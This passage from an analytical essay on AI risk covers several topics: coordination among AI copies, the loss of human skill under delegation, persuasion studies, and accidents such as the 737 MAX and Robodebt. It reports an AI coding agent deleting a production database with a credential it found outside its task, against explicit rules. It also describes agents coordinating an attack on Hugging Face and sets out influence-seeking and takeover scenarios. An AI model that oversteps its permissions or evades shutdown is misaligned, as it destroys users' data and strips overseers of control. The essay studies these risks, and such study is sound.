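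The calculation also assumes that machines built for training are just as efficient at running copies, and that the developer uses all of them that way. In *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023*, the researcher Shulman points out that software can be copied freely, but that with hardware it matters how much people spend. He adds that a developer might use some of its computing to train larger models instead of running more copies. The copies would also need useful work, and a hundred thousand of them waiting for the same laboratory experiment would not finish much sooner than a hundred.

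Amodei describes something similar, based on more recent hardware. His "country of geniuses in a datacenter" is millions of instances, each more able than a Nobel Prize winner and working at 10 to 100 times human speed, running on the computing clusters he expects by about 2027. Five million instances at ten times human speed would do 50 million person-years of thinking in a year. Later in the essay, Amodei gives the country a population of 50 million, the same number, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’*. He writes there that such a country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. He accepts that the response time of the physical world may limit the instances' speed.

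Karnofsky and Amodei both assume that the copies would act together. Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that people consistently build AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and he mentions only in a footnote that the systems could email one another. Amodei describes his "country" as making a choice as though it were one person. The numbers help show what a united population of AIs might do, but they aren't evidence that the AIs would be united.

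### Why a billion users do not make one actor

Many instances of an AI model can act as one only if they have a shared aim, a way to coordinate, and the opportunity to act together. A model with a billion users may have one instance helping a student with an essay and another checking invoices on a different continent. Neither has a record of the other's work, and they cannot exchange messages unless somebody has connected them.

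Instances with identical weights respond alike to the same input, so if training has left a model with a lasting aim, every instance has it, just as every instance has the model's faults. But much of what an instance pursues at a given moment comes from its instructions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 different aims without changing its weights, using it to argue for political positions in one experiment and to raise money for a children's charity in another.

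A shared disposition can bring copies of an AI into conflict. If every instance aims to keep itself running, two instances on a crowded server have conflicting interests. Identical weights favour cooperation only when the copies aim for an outcome in the world that they can promote together.

Copies of one model have an unusual advantage in coordinating, because each can guess what the others will do by working out what it would do in their place. This helps most when they all face the same situation, and it does not give them a way to communicate or a shared memory. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on two different models and divided up their work through an improvised message board. They did not need identical weights to coordinate, and having a way to communicate seems to have mattered more. They were also doing similar tasks inside one company's systems, where coordinating is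 much easier than across a billion unrelated conversations.

People give the instances the opportunity to act together by deciding where they run and with what authority. An outside event might determine when they act. Paul Christiano, who founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center, suggests in *What failure looks like* (2019) that an unrecoverable failure would probably begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. Copies that all read the same news about such an event could respond to it in the same way without communicating. This is a conjecture, and Christiano's post offers no experiment to support it. A reader's comment on the post adds that AI-run economies could have much greater economies of scale, because AIs can become clones of each other and avoid coordination costs that people face. Christiano thinks this would make his scenario worse, though the scenario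 does not depend on it.

Wide deployment alone gives a model reach and perhaps gives its copies a common disposition, but this is much less than having influence of its own. Still, an AI can become very hard to remove even if its copies never act together.

### The delegation loop

Suppose an insurance company gives an AI its simplest claims to settle. The AI settles them faster than the staff did and with fewer complaints, so after a year the managers let it settle most claims without review. They now need fewer claims handlers and stop training new ones. When the experienced handlers retire, the company loses their knowledge of how local garages inflate repair bills. The company then connects the AI to its bank accounts and its network of repairers, since nobody else deals with claims now. Ten years later the managers still have the legal right to switch the AI off, but if they do, the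 company will not be able to pay its customers' claims.

The company gave the AI more authority because it performed well, and that extra authority led the company to lose the skill and knowledge it would need to take the authority back. In the small model, good performance raises G, the authority people grant, and the loss of skill lowers W, the authority they are able to withdraw, while S can stay at zero.

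The cost of withdrawal can rise slowly and then very quickly. Say the company needs 200 handlers to manage without the AI, and each experienced handler can train two new ones a year, so that the number of handlers triples annually. If n handlers remain, rebuilding takes

*T = ln(200 / n) ÷ ln 3 years*

Rebuilding would take about eight months with 100 handlers left, 2.1 years with 20, and 3.4 years with 5. With none, the company could not rebuild from within. If it could survive at most one year of disrupted service, it could no longer practically withdraw the AI once fewer than about 67 handlers remained. Nothing visible would change at that point, because the AI would settle claims just as well with 66 handlers employed as with 68.

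Skills can start to disappear before AI is good enough to replace them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and workers stop investing in abilities that they expect machines to take over. A young person who thinks AI will soon settle insurance claims has little reason to learn to do it. The resulting shortage of claims handlers becomes a reason to use the AI.

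People may also understand the AI less well as its use spreads. Christiano says in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* that people have a better chance of understanding AI systems when there are fewer of them and each deployment gets more human labour.

Poor results can break the loop by persuading managers to take authority back, although people often trust automation more than its record justifies. A company could also guard against the loop by paying some handlers to keep settling claims by hand, but this costs money every year and looks wasteful as long as the AI works.

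### From one company to a whole economy

A single insurer in this position could hire handlers from its rivals, unless the rivals had all done the same thing. Christiano wrote about the economy-wide version in *Three impacts of machine intelligence* (2014), where he expected much faster growth, very low human wages, and a future shaped by non-human values. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he imagined people delegating work to 100 billion AI "employees". By then there would be no other way to get the work done, and the AIs together would be powerful enough to stop anyone who tried to reverse the change.

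*What failure looks like* explains why such a workforce might serve people badly. AI makes it easier to pursue whatever people can measure, so society may get fewer reported crimes instead of less crime, and higher reported satisfaction instead of better lives. Christiano also worries that training could produce systems that seek influence. Such a system would score well in training because that is how it gains influence, and testers could not easily distinguish it from a system that simply did what they wanted. At first it would gain influence mainly by being useful and looking harmless. Christiano does not know how often training would produce such systems, and the argument depends heavily on that.

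In 2021, Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, described a related scenario called the "production web". In this scenario, companies that automate their management trade with one another faster than people can follow. Their boards can no longer tell whether the companies are serving the public or merely placating it. By the time people are sure that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, the factories are too widespread and too closely tied to everyday needs for anyone to stop them. They gradually use up farmland and drinking water, which people need but machines do not. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) includes the production web among its forecasting scenarios and uses the term "systemic risks" for dangers that can arise even if no single AI behaves badly.

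"Gradual Disempowerment", by Kulveit and colleagues, gives the most complete account of why institutions might stop serving people. It argues that institutions' need for human labour and cooperation matters at least as much as the direct control people have through voting and consumer choice. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP and pay for labour about 60%, so businesses mostly use people to make things that people want. Governments need citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI did this work, institutions would have less reason to look after people, and strikes and protests would be much less effective. The paper compares this to oil states, which can listen less to their citizens because they depend less on taxing them.

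Kulveit and colleagues argue that if governments taxed the profits of AI and shared out the money, this would protect incomes but leave citizens dependent on a state that no longer depended on them. They also expect the early stages to look prosperous. In their simplified model, wages rise for some time and then collapse before automation is complete. In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable but lose their say over what the economy produces. In the severe one, they cannot afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

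I think this is the strongest version of the argument because it needs neither a hostile AI nor cooperation between copies. For the same reason, it does not show that an AI gains influence of its own, since people could lose control of an economy without any machine acquiring it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. But AI depends on chip factories, power stations and contracts that courts will enforce. If AI damaged the institutions behind these, its progress might stall, and the result could be a crisis that people notice instead of a slow and comfortable decline.

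### Does better software take power from its owners?

*Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, by the research group AI Impacts, sets out a shorter argument. In this argument, AI becomes much better than people at making decisions, or much cheaper or faster, so people hand most decisions over to it. AI also starts making decisions that nobody gave it, because it is skilled enough to manipulate situations. People then lose control of the future, which turns out badly by human standards.

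The page's main counterargument is that owning far superior software does not generally seem to disempower people, even when the software makes many "decisions" in carrying out their wishes. Chess programs have beaten every human champion for years but have no power over chess federations. A driver who lets a navigation app choose thousands of turns still chooses the destination, knows whether the car has arrived, and could find the way without the app.

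The navigation app example shows fairly well when this reply fails. It fails when the user cannot judge the result. AI Impacts quotes Cotra's analogy of an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child cannot tell an honest applicant from one who is good at interviews, and references or trial periods do not solve the problem. The reply also fails when the software begins to choose the destination, as when a government asks an AI which problems to work on, or when the user has forgotten how to drive.

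Shareholders already delegate to managers who understand the business far better than they do, and they usually keep control. They can hire auditors and replace the managers, and managers who steal may go to prison. Superior ability alone therefore does not take power from people. But prison does not deter an AI, and auditing may be much less useful if the auditor and the replacement manager are copies of the same model. The argument that people will lose power because they are less capable becomes much stronger if the AI also provides the evidence people use to judge it, or if they have no alternative they understand.

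### What the persuasion experiments show

An AI might also keep its authority by persuading people to let it. Hackenburg and colleagues tested how persuasive current models are in four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 text conversations involving 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, talked with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

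The human persuaders had strong incentives. Every group except the random online workers had a top prize of £1,000. The elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
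| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead over the coached debaters is based on its result in the same experiment, while the other rows use its average over three experiments. The coached debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34% for the human groups.

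The AI's lead over the coached debaters seems to come mostly from how much it wrote. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, the lead disappeared. Making more checkable claims was associated with being more persuasive, and the association was about as strong for inaccurate claims as for accurate ones. Participants were also poor at noticing inaccuracies, which suggests that a supervisor who relies on an AI's own account of its work could miss them too.

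In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence over the control group, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by about 7 pence.

These effects faded. When the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, usually ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. When participants got another chance to donate after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

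This is good evidence that AI can win a single written argument with a stranger, but weak evidence about lasting power. The researchers also chose the positions, so the AI was serving their aims. The delegation loop depends on the manager or minister who decides whether to renew an AI's authority. That person might consult the system every day for years, and the experiments did not test whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effect. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that companies supplying persuasive models could gain influence, since they can decide which positions the models will argue for. That would concentrate power in human hands, which is a separate problem from escape risk.

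### Competition and conflict

Managers may see the delegation loop coming and still feel unable to leave it. In a hypothetical example, two freight companies each earn £10 million a year while their staff check every important decision their AI makes. If one drops the checks, it earns £14 million and its slower rival earns £5 million. If both drop them, more errors get through and each earns £9 million. Each company earns more by dropping the checks whatever the other does, so both drop them and end up with £9 million instead of £10 million. The result would be different if errors were expensive enough or if customers paid extra for careful work.

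Kulveit and colleagues expect competitive pressure to make strict human oversight a serious disadvantage for companies, and they describe a similar pressure on governments. A state that relies on people for defence or economic planning may fall behind one that gives more power to AI. Rulers also have reason to delegate to AI because human officials can refuse orders or build up power of their own, while a well-controlled AI would do neither. But officials' ability to refuse orders also helps keep governments in check.

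War could make the pressure worse. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) considers civil wars, proxy wars and conflicts other than direct war between great powers. It suggests that armies short of time may deploy AI before it is safe, and that weakened states may use it to replace officials they have lost. Fighting could also make it harder to notice that a system is out of control, or to identify whose it is.

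The study describes this scenario as its most speculative part and gives no numerical estimates for it. The scenario depends on smaller states and armed groups obtaining very capable AI. The study also notes that armies may prefer predictable systems, and that an AI that assists officials without replacing them could leave oversight intact. Even so, authority granted in wartime could be especially hard to withdraw, because commanders don't want to retrain their staff during a campaign.

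### Authority that nobody can take back

The delegation loop involves both risks. People grant all of the authority, as in delegated-authority risk. But a highly capable AI could, without breaking any rules, gain influence that its operators can no longer withdraw, which is a form of escape risk.

In the earlier example from the small model of authority, an AI's authority shrank because its 40 units were below the threshold of 50. If the loss of skilled staff then means people can withdraw only 3 units per period instead of 5, the threshold falls to 30. The same AI now gains 4 units per period and loses 3, so its authority grows even though it has become no more capable and has taken nothing.

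A limited system that doesn't seek influence can still become too important to switch off, and people then have to live with its faults. If someone does order it shut down, it will stop, and so will the service it provides. Christiano worries that when leaders try to shut down a capable system that seeks influence, the order will have no effect. Until then, organisations using either kind of system may look alike from outside, because the AI performs well and the people who used to do the work have gone.

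## How a limited system with wide authority causes harm

The insurance company in the earlier example took ten years to lose the ability to switch off its AI. A limited system can do great harm much sooner, sometimes on its first day, and it can do so even when every part works as its makers intended. Engineers have studied such accidents for decades, mostly in aircraft, power stations and chemical plants, and one of their basic tools is the control loop.

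### The control loop

In a control loop, a sensor measures a process, and a controller uses the measurement to update its internal picture of that process. The controller, which can be a program or a person, applies decision rules to this picture and sends a command. The command changes the process, and the sensor measures the change as feedback. In the grid example, the forecasting model measures demand, estimates how close the grid is to instability, decides whether to disconnect a district, and then measures the result.

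A controller acts on its internal model of the process it controls, and that model may be wrong. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of a controller that treats an aircraft as descending when it is climbing. Its command would be dangerous even if its decision rules were perfect.

The most probable cause of the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander, according to the agency, was that its software shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the ground. The software was supposed to switch the engines off when sensors in the legs detected touchdown, but the sensors also produced a false signal when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this signal, but nobody put it in the software's requirements, and the software probably treated it as a landing. NASA could not confirm this because the lander sent no data during its descent. According to this reconstruction, the sensors,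 software and engines all did what their specifications required.

Another of their cases was less serious. A car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled them if they moved with the engine off, as parked cars do on a ferry. The cars would not start at the port, and the ferries were stuck until enough tow trucks arrived. An engineer who tested the device and the ferry separately would have found nothing wrong with either.

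### Four kinds of unsafe action

Leveson and Thomas sort unsafe commands into four kinds. The aircraft examples in the table are theirs, and the grid examples apply the same scheme to the forecasting model.

| Unsafe action | Automatic brakes on an aircraft | Forecasting model on a grid |
|---|---|---|
| A needed action is missing | The brakes do not engage after landing | The model leaves a district connected while the grid is failing |
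| A harmful action is given | The brakes engage during take-off | The model cuts off a district when the grid is stable |
| The timing or order is wrong | The brakes engage too late after touchdown | The model reconnects districts before enough power stations are running |
| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | The brakes release before the aircraft has slowed enough | The model keeps a district dark after the danger has passed |

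Whether a command in the table is safe depends on when it is given. Braking is necessary after landing but dangerous during take-off, so an analyst has to identify the circumstances in which each command would cause harm. The first row also shows that a system can cause harm by doing nothing. If a grid depends on a model to shed load in an emergency, switching the model off at the wrong moment could cause the blackout that the operators want to prevent.

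Leveson and Thomas say that the four kinds cover every possible unsafe command. This seems right, but an analyst can still overlook the circumstances that make a command unsafe. The method deliberately considers the worst case and does not estimate how likely it is. Leveson and Thomas report that, in every comparison so far, it found all the accident scenarios that older methods found and many more. Leveson developed the method, so independent comparisons would be more convincing.

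### New faults from machine learning

In a conventional program, an engineer writes the decision rules and another engineer can read them. A machine-learning system derives its rules from examples, and those rules may not work in conditions the examples did not include.

Suppose the grid model learned from ten mild summers. On familiar days it makes a serious error 0.1% of the time, but on unfamiliar days it does so 20% of the time. If one day in a hundred is unfamiliar, the overall error rate is

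*0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 20% ≈ 0.3%*

The model is right 99.7% of the time, but two-thirds of its errors happen on the rare unfamiliar days. Those are also likely to be days of extreme heat or damaged lines, when an error does the most harm. Testing the model on more days from the same ten summers would reveal almost none of this problem.

*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers at Australia's national science agency, finds a similar gap between research and practice. Researchers often test AI offline and assume they can inspect the model. Operators of critical infrastructure must keep their services running, have little time for testing, and often depend on a supplier's model they cannot examine.

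People can also give a system the wrong objective. Many American hospitals used an algorithm to select patients for extra care. Its developers had trained it to predict each patient's future medical costs as a substitute for medical need. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm rated them as healthier. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues calculated that correcting this bias would raise the Black share of patients selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The algorithm predicted costs well, so testing the accuracy of its cost predictions would not have revealed the problem.

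People may also be unable to explain a particular decision. Thapa and colleagues imagine an assistant that advises staff in a grid control room. An attacker corrupts a document the assistant consults, and the assistant recommends a switching action that looks plausible but is unsafe. The operator, tired and short of time, accepts the advice because it seems to follow procedure. Other tools then reuse the false information. The scenario is invented, but the difficulty is realistic, because operators need some reason to doubt a recommendation before they overrule it, and an opaque system gives them few reasons to do so.

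### The Boeing 737 MAX

One of the best-documented failures of a narrow controller involved the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which used no machine learning. MCAS was part of the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that entered service in 2017. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their size and position affected how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. MCAS compensated by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted.

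MCAS depended on the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two sensors to measure it, but MCAS used only one at a time. An alert was supposed to warn the pilots when the two readings differed, but it did not work on most of the aircraft because Boeing's software had tied it to an optional display that most airlines had not bought.

Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only when a second signal, a high g-force, was present. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, giving it more authority while requiring less evidence before it acted. The new version could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees at a time, about four times as far, and no longer needed the second signal.

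The total movement could also exceed 2.5 degrees. MCAS stopped when a pilot corrected the movement with the switches on the control column, but it started again five seconds after the pilot released them if the sensor still showed a high angle. With a faulty sensor, this cycle could repeat throughout the flight.

The pilots knew nothing about MCAS. In March 2016 Boeing asked the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), to let it leave the system out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. In a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the extension of MCAS to lower speeds. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that a crew would recognise and correct a false activation within about four seconds. But *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the transport committee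 of the US House of Representatives, describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic.

#### The two crashes

In October 2018 mechanics fitted a replacement sensor to a MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air. According to the final report by Indonesia's transport safety committee (2019), the sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly on the next flight. The crew, with help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit, cut the power to the stabiliser motor and landed safely. But they did not fully record what had happened.

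The next morning, on 29 October, another crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times. The captain kept correcting it, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were smaller. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea about eleven minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

Boeing and the FAA then reminded pilots how to cut power to the motor, and Boeing began to rewrite the software. In December the FAA estimated internally that, without a correction, the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, but the aircraft kept flying.

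On 10 March 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX began to give false readings shortly after take-off. The pilots followed the new guidance and cut power to the stabiliser's motor, but by then they were flying too fast to move the stabiliser with the manual wheel. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The crash killed 157 people, bringing the toll from the two accidents to 346. Ethiopia's investigators blamed MCAS in their 2022 report. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed that MCAS was a cause but argued that the report gave too little weight to the crew's handling of the aircraft, including their failure to reduce thrust.

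In terms of the four kinds, MCAS gave a harmful command and kept repeating it. The later correction addressed each weakness. MCAS now compares both sensors and does nothing if they disagree by too much. It acts only once for each event, and it can never move the stabiliser further than a pilot can counter with the control column.

In the small model of authority, S was zero, because MCAS never gained any power for itself. Regulators could therefore withdraw all its authority at once. Within days of the second crash they had grounded all 387 aircraft, and the United States kept the MAX grounded for twenty months. Regulators could have grounded the aircraft after the first crash, more than four months before the second, but people had not yet accepted that MCAS was too dangerous to keep in service.

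### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme had authority over people's finances. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used it to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office usually held only annual totals. The scheme divided the annual total by 26 and compared the result with the income the person had reported.

Consider a student who earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half. She claims benefits only while she has no work, and correctly reports that she earns nothing. Her annual income is A$13,000, which averages A$500 a fortnight. The scheme therefore attributes A$500 of undeclared income to each of the 13 fortnights in which she claimed. If benefits fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, an invented rule for this example, she would receive a bill for

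*13 × 0.5 × (500 − 100) = A$2,600*

She owes nothing, but has to prove it with payslips that may be several years old. If she does not reply, the debt stands.

The scheme wrongly treated average earnings as a record of what someone earned in a particular fortnight. Its arithmetic was correct, and the tax data usually were too. Officials had checked about 20,000 such cases a year before the scheme, which at its height started about that many every week. The Federal Court of Australia found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from roughly 433,000 people.

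A royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel" in its 2023 report. It heard from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives after the government pursued them for debts. It also found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way was probably unlawful.

People complained about Robodebt early, and tribunals ruled against individual debts. An appeal would have brought the question before a higher court, but the department did not appeal, and the scheme continued. The feedback failed because it reached the people in charge without changing what they did. MCAS killed people within minutes, but Robodebt did its damage through hundreds of thousands of letters over several years, and officials could have switched it off on any working day in that time.

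### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company whose software lets car rental firms manage bookings, payments and vehicles. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted its production database, the one its customers were using. The company's founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in detail in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was the programming tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and it was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the software for testing.

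The agent ran into a problem with its credentials and decided to solve it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It found a credential it could use for this in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that credential to manage web addresses, but Railway did not limit credentials to particular operations, so it could be used to delete anything. Crane says he did not know this.

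A single command deleted the database in nine seconds, and Railway asked for no confirmation. Railway kept its backups in the same volume as the data, so those were deleted too. The latest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next day, customers arrived to collect cars that the rental firms had no record of, and Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* reports that PocketOS eventually recovered its data.

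Crane is a primary source, but he was angry with both suppliers and had already contacted lawyers. He also relies on the agent's later explanation that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. The Verge advises some caution about that explanation. A language model's explanation of an action can be plausible without being a reliable guide to what caused the action. The excessive permissions and missing backups are better evidence because they do not depend on the agent's account.

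The agent was authorized to work on a test system but also had access to the live one. Crane stresses that it was the most capable model he could buy and that he had given it explicit rules against destructive actions. Its capability may have made things worse, since a weaker agent might have stopped at the first error instead of searching for another credential. The agent also used a power that nobody meant to give it, so the incident resembles escape risk. But it kept nothing for itself, and the harm came from one badly judged command.

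### Why a human supervisor often fails to help

In each of these cases, people could have stopped the system or limited its authority beforehand. One reason people often fail to do so is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions even when other evidence contradicts them.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and grade how suspicious each one looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI but actually chosen by the researchers. The suggested grades were correct for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

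| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The table shows that a wrong suggestion misled even the most experienced group more than half the time, and that experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. A hospital that looked only at ordinary results could conclude that it no longer needed its most experienced staff, because their skill is visible mainly when the machine is wrong. The study had only five very experienced readers, and few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong on 12 images out of 40. But rarer errors might be even harder to catch, because readers would have less reason to expect them.

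Supervisors may also have too little time. If a system does harm at a steady rate, the damage before someone stops it is

*damage = rate of harm × (time to notice + time to decide + time to act)*

If a grid model wrongly disconnects a district every two seconds and the operator needs 30 seconds to respond, it will disconnect 15 districts. Nobody could have stopped the PocketOS deletion once it had started. People can avoid having to react in time by requiring approval before the system acts, but reviewers need enough time to do the job. If officials had spent 15 minutes on each of Robodebt's 20,000 cases a week, they would have needed 5,000 hours, or about 125 people working full time, and the government had introduced automation partly to avoid employing them.

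Skills can also fade, as they did among the insurance company's claims handlers. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish clinics where doctors had begun to use AI to find growths that can become cancerous. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so differences in patients or doctors' workload might explain some of the fall. But the result suggests that a supervisor can lose skill within months, even while still doing part of the work by hand.

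These weaknesses can combine. Thapa and colleagues list unsafe handoffs as one way people lose effective control of infrastructure. Automation tends to hand control back when it meets something it cannot deal with. The supervisor then has to take over a difficult situation at short notice, perhaps after months with little practice.

### Nuclear warning and command

A limited system could probably do the most harm if it were used in nuclear warning and command. Leaders may have only minutes to respond to an apparent attack, and nobody can recall a missile after launch.

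On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the command centre near Moscow, reported a malfunction to his superiors. In later interviews he said that he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, that he did not trust the new system, and that ground radar had detected no missiles. Soviet investigators concluded that a satellite had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of missile engines.

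Much of this story depends on Petrov's own memory. He did not have the authority to order a launch, so nobody knows what would have happened if he had reported the alarm as real. But his understanding of the situation did not depend only on the satellite, whereas MCAS had no second source of information and treated a false reading as fact.

Petrov's doubt was also statistically reasonable. Suppose a warning system never misses an attack but gives one false alarm a year, and the chance of an attack in a given year is 1 in 1,000. Over a thousand years it would give about a thousand false alarms and one true one, so the chance that any single alarm was real would be about 0.1%. If a crisis raised the yearly chance of attack to 1 in 10, the chance that an alarm was real would rise to about 9%. The alarm would still probably be false, but leaders would find it much harder to ignore.

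#### Simulated crises with language models

Armed forces are exploring language models as aids to analysis and planning, which raises the question of what the models would advise in a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. The models played 21 games against one another and against copies of themselves, totaling 329 turns.

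On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time. The options ran from complete surrender to full-scale nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one to represent an accident, and told only that model that it was accidental.

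In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for limited use on a battlefield. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent reduced its level of violence only 25% of the time.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne suggests that its training had given it a preference for restraint, which gave way when the alternative was certain defeat. A model that seems cautious in one kind of test may therefore not be cautious in another.

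Full-scale nuclear war broke out three times in Payne's simulations. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, according to the main text, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear action and a simulated accident escalated it to full-scale war, although some of Payne's footnotes describe these as GPT-5.2's own choices.

The rules of the game may explain much of this. The side that escalated more on a turn gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won. A side that conceded therefore tended to lose territory, and the fictional leaders did not have to live with the consequences of a nuclear war. Some scenarios also described a model's opportunity as one that might never come again. No humans played for comparison, and Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all the findings. The games show that these models will use nuclear weapons in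 a contest that rewards escalation, but not how often they would recommend using nuclear weapons to a real government.

A larger study gave a different impression. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to choose among fixed options in 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation. They varied the wording and the country the model was advising, asked each question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers about escalation. Threats were more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

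GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the contrast cannot be due only to the choice of models. Part of it comes from the way the two studies count. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two players, which makes about 31 decisions per game. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, it would occur in

*1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47%*

of games. A tendency that looks small in a single answer can therefore become large over a long crisis. The rest of the gap probably comes from having an opponent who strikes back and rules that reward escalation, neither of which Jensen and colleagues included. Their questions also left out many things that a real adviser might suggest, such as private talks or a request for more information.

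The most worrying result is that the models were inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of these questions, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. A government that asked such a model only once would not know whether asking again would produce different advice. Models also chose a nuclear threat or strike more often when they advised North Korea (31% of answers) than when they advised the United States (10%). This gap may partly reflect real differences in strategy between the countries, so it is not necessarily a bias.

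#### Promises of human control

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They list the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan, but not Israel or North Korea. The American and Chinese presidents affirmed the principle together in November 2024.

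These commitments make it less likely that a state will openly give a machine the authority to launch, but they do not necessarily cover software that interprets satellite data, estimates an enemy's intentions or prepares a list of options. Jensen and colleagues warn that language models used for such tasks could influence decision-makers even if a person always makes the final choice. Petrov had ground radar to compare with the satellite's report. If all of a leader's information had passed through the same model, the leader might have only minutes to decide and no independent source to check it against.

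## How one fault can strike many places at once

The forty grid operators in the earlier example all lost power because of one misplaced decimal point in the forecasting model they shared. If each had bought a different model, an equally bad error in one of them would have cut off only one operator's customers, and the other thirty-nine operators could have sent power. Sharing a system means that one fault can make many sites fail on the same day, even though it does not make a fault more likely at any particular site.

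### The arithmetic of shared failure

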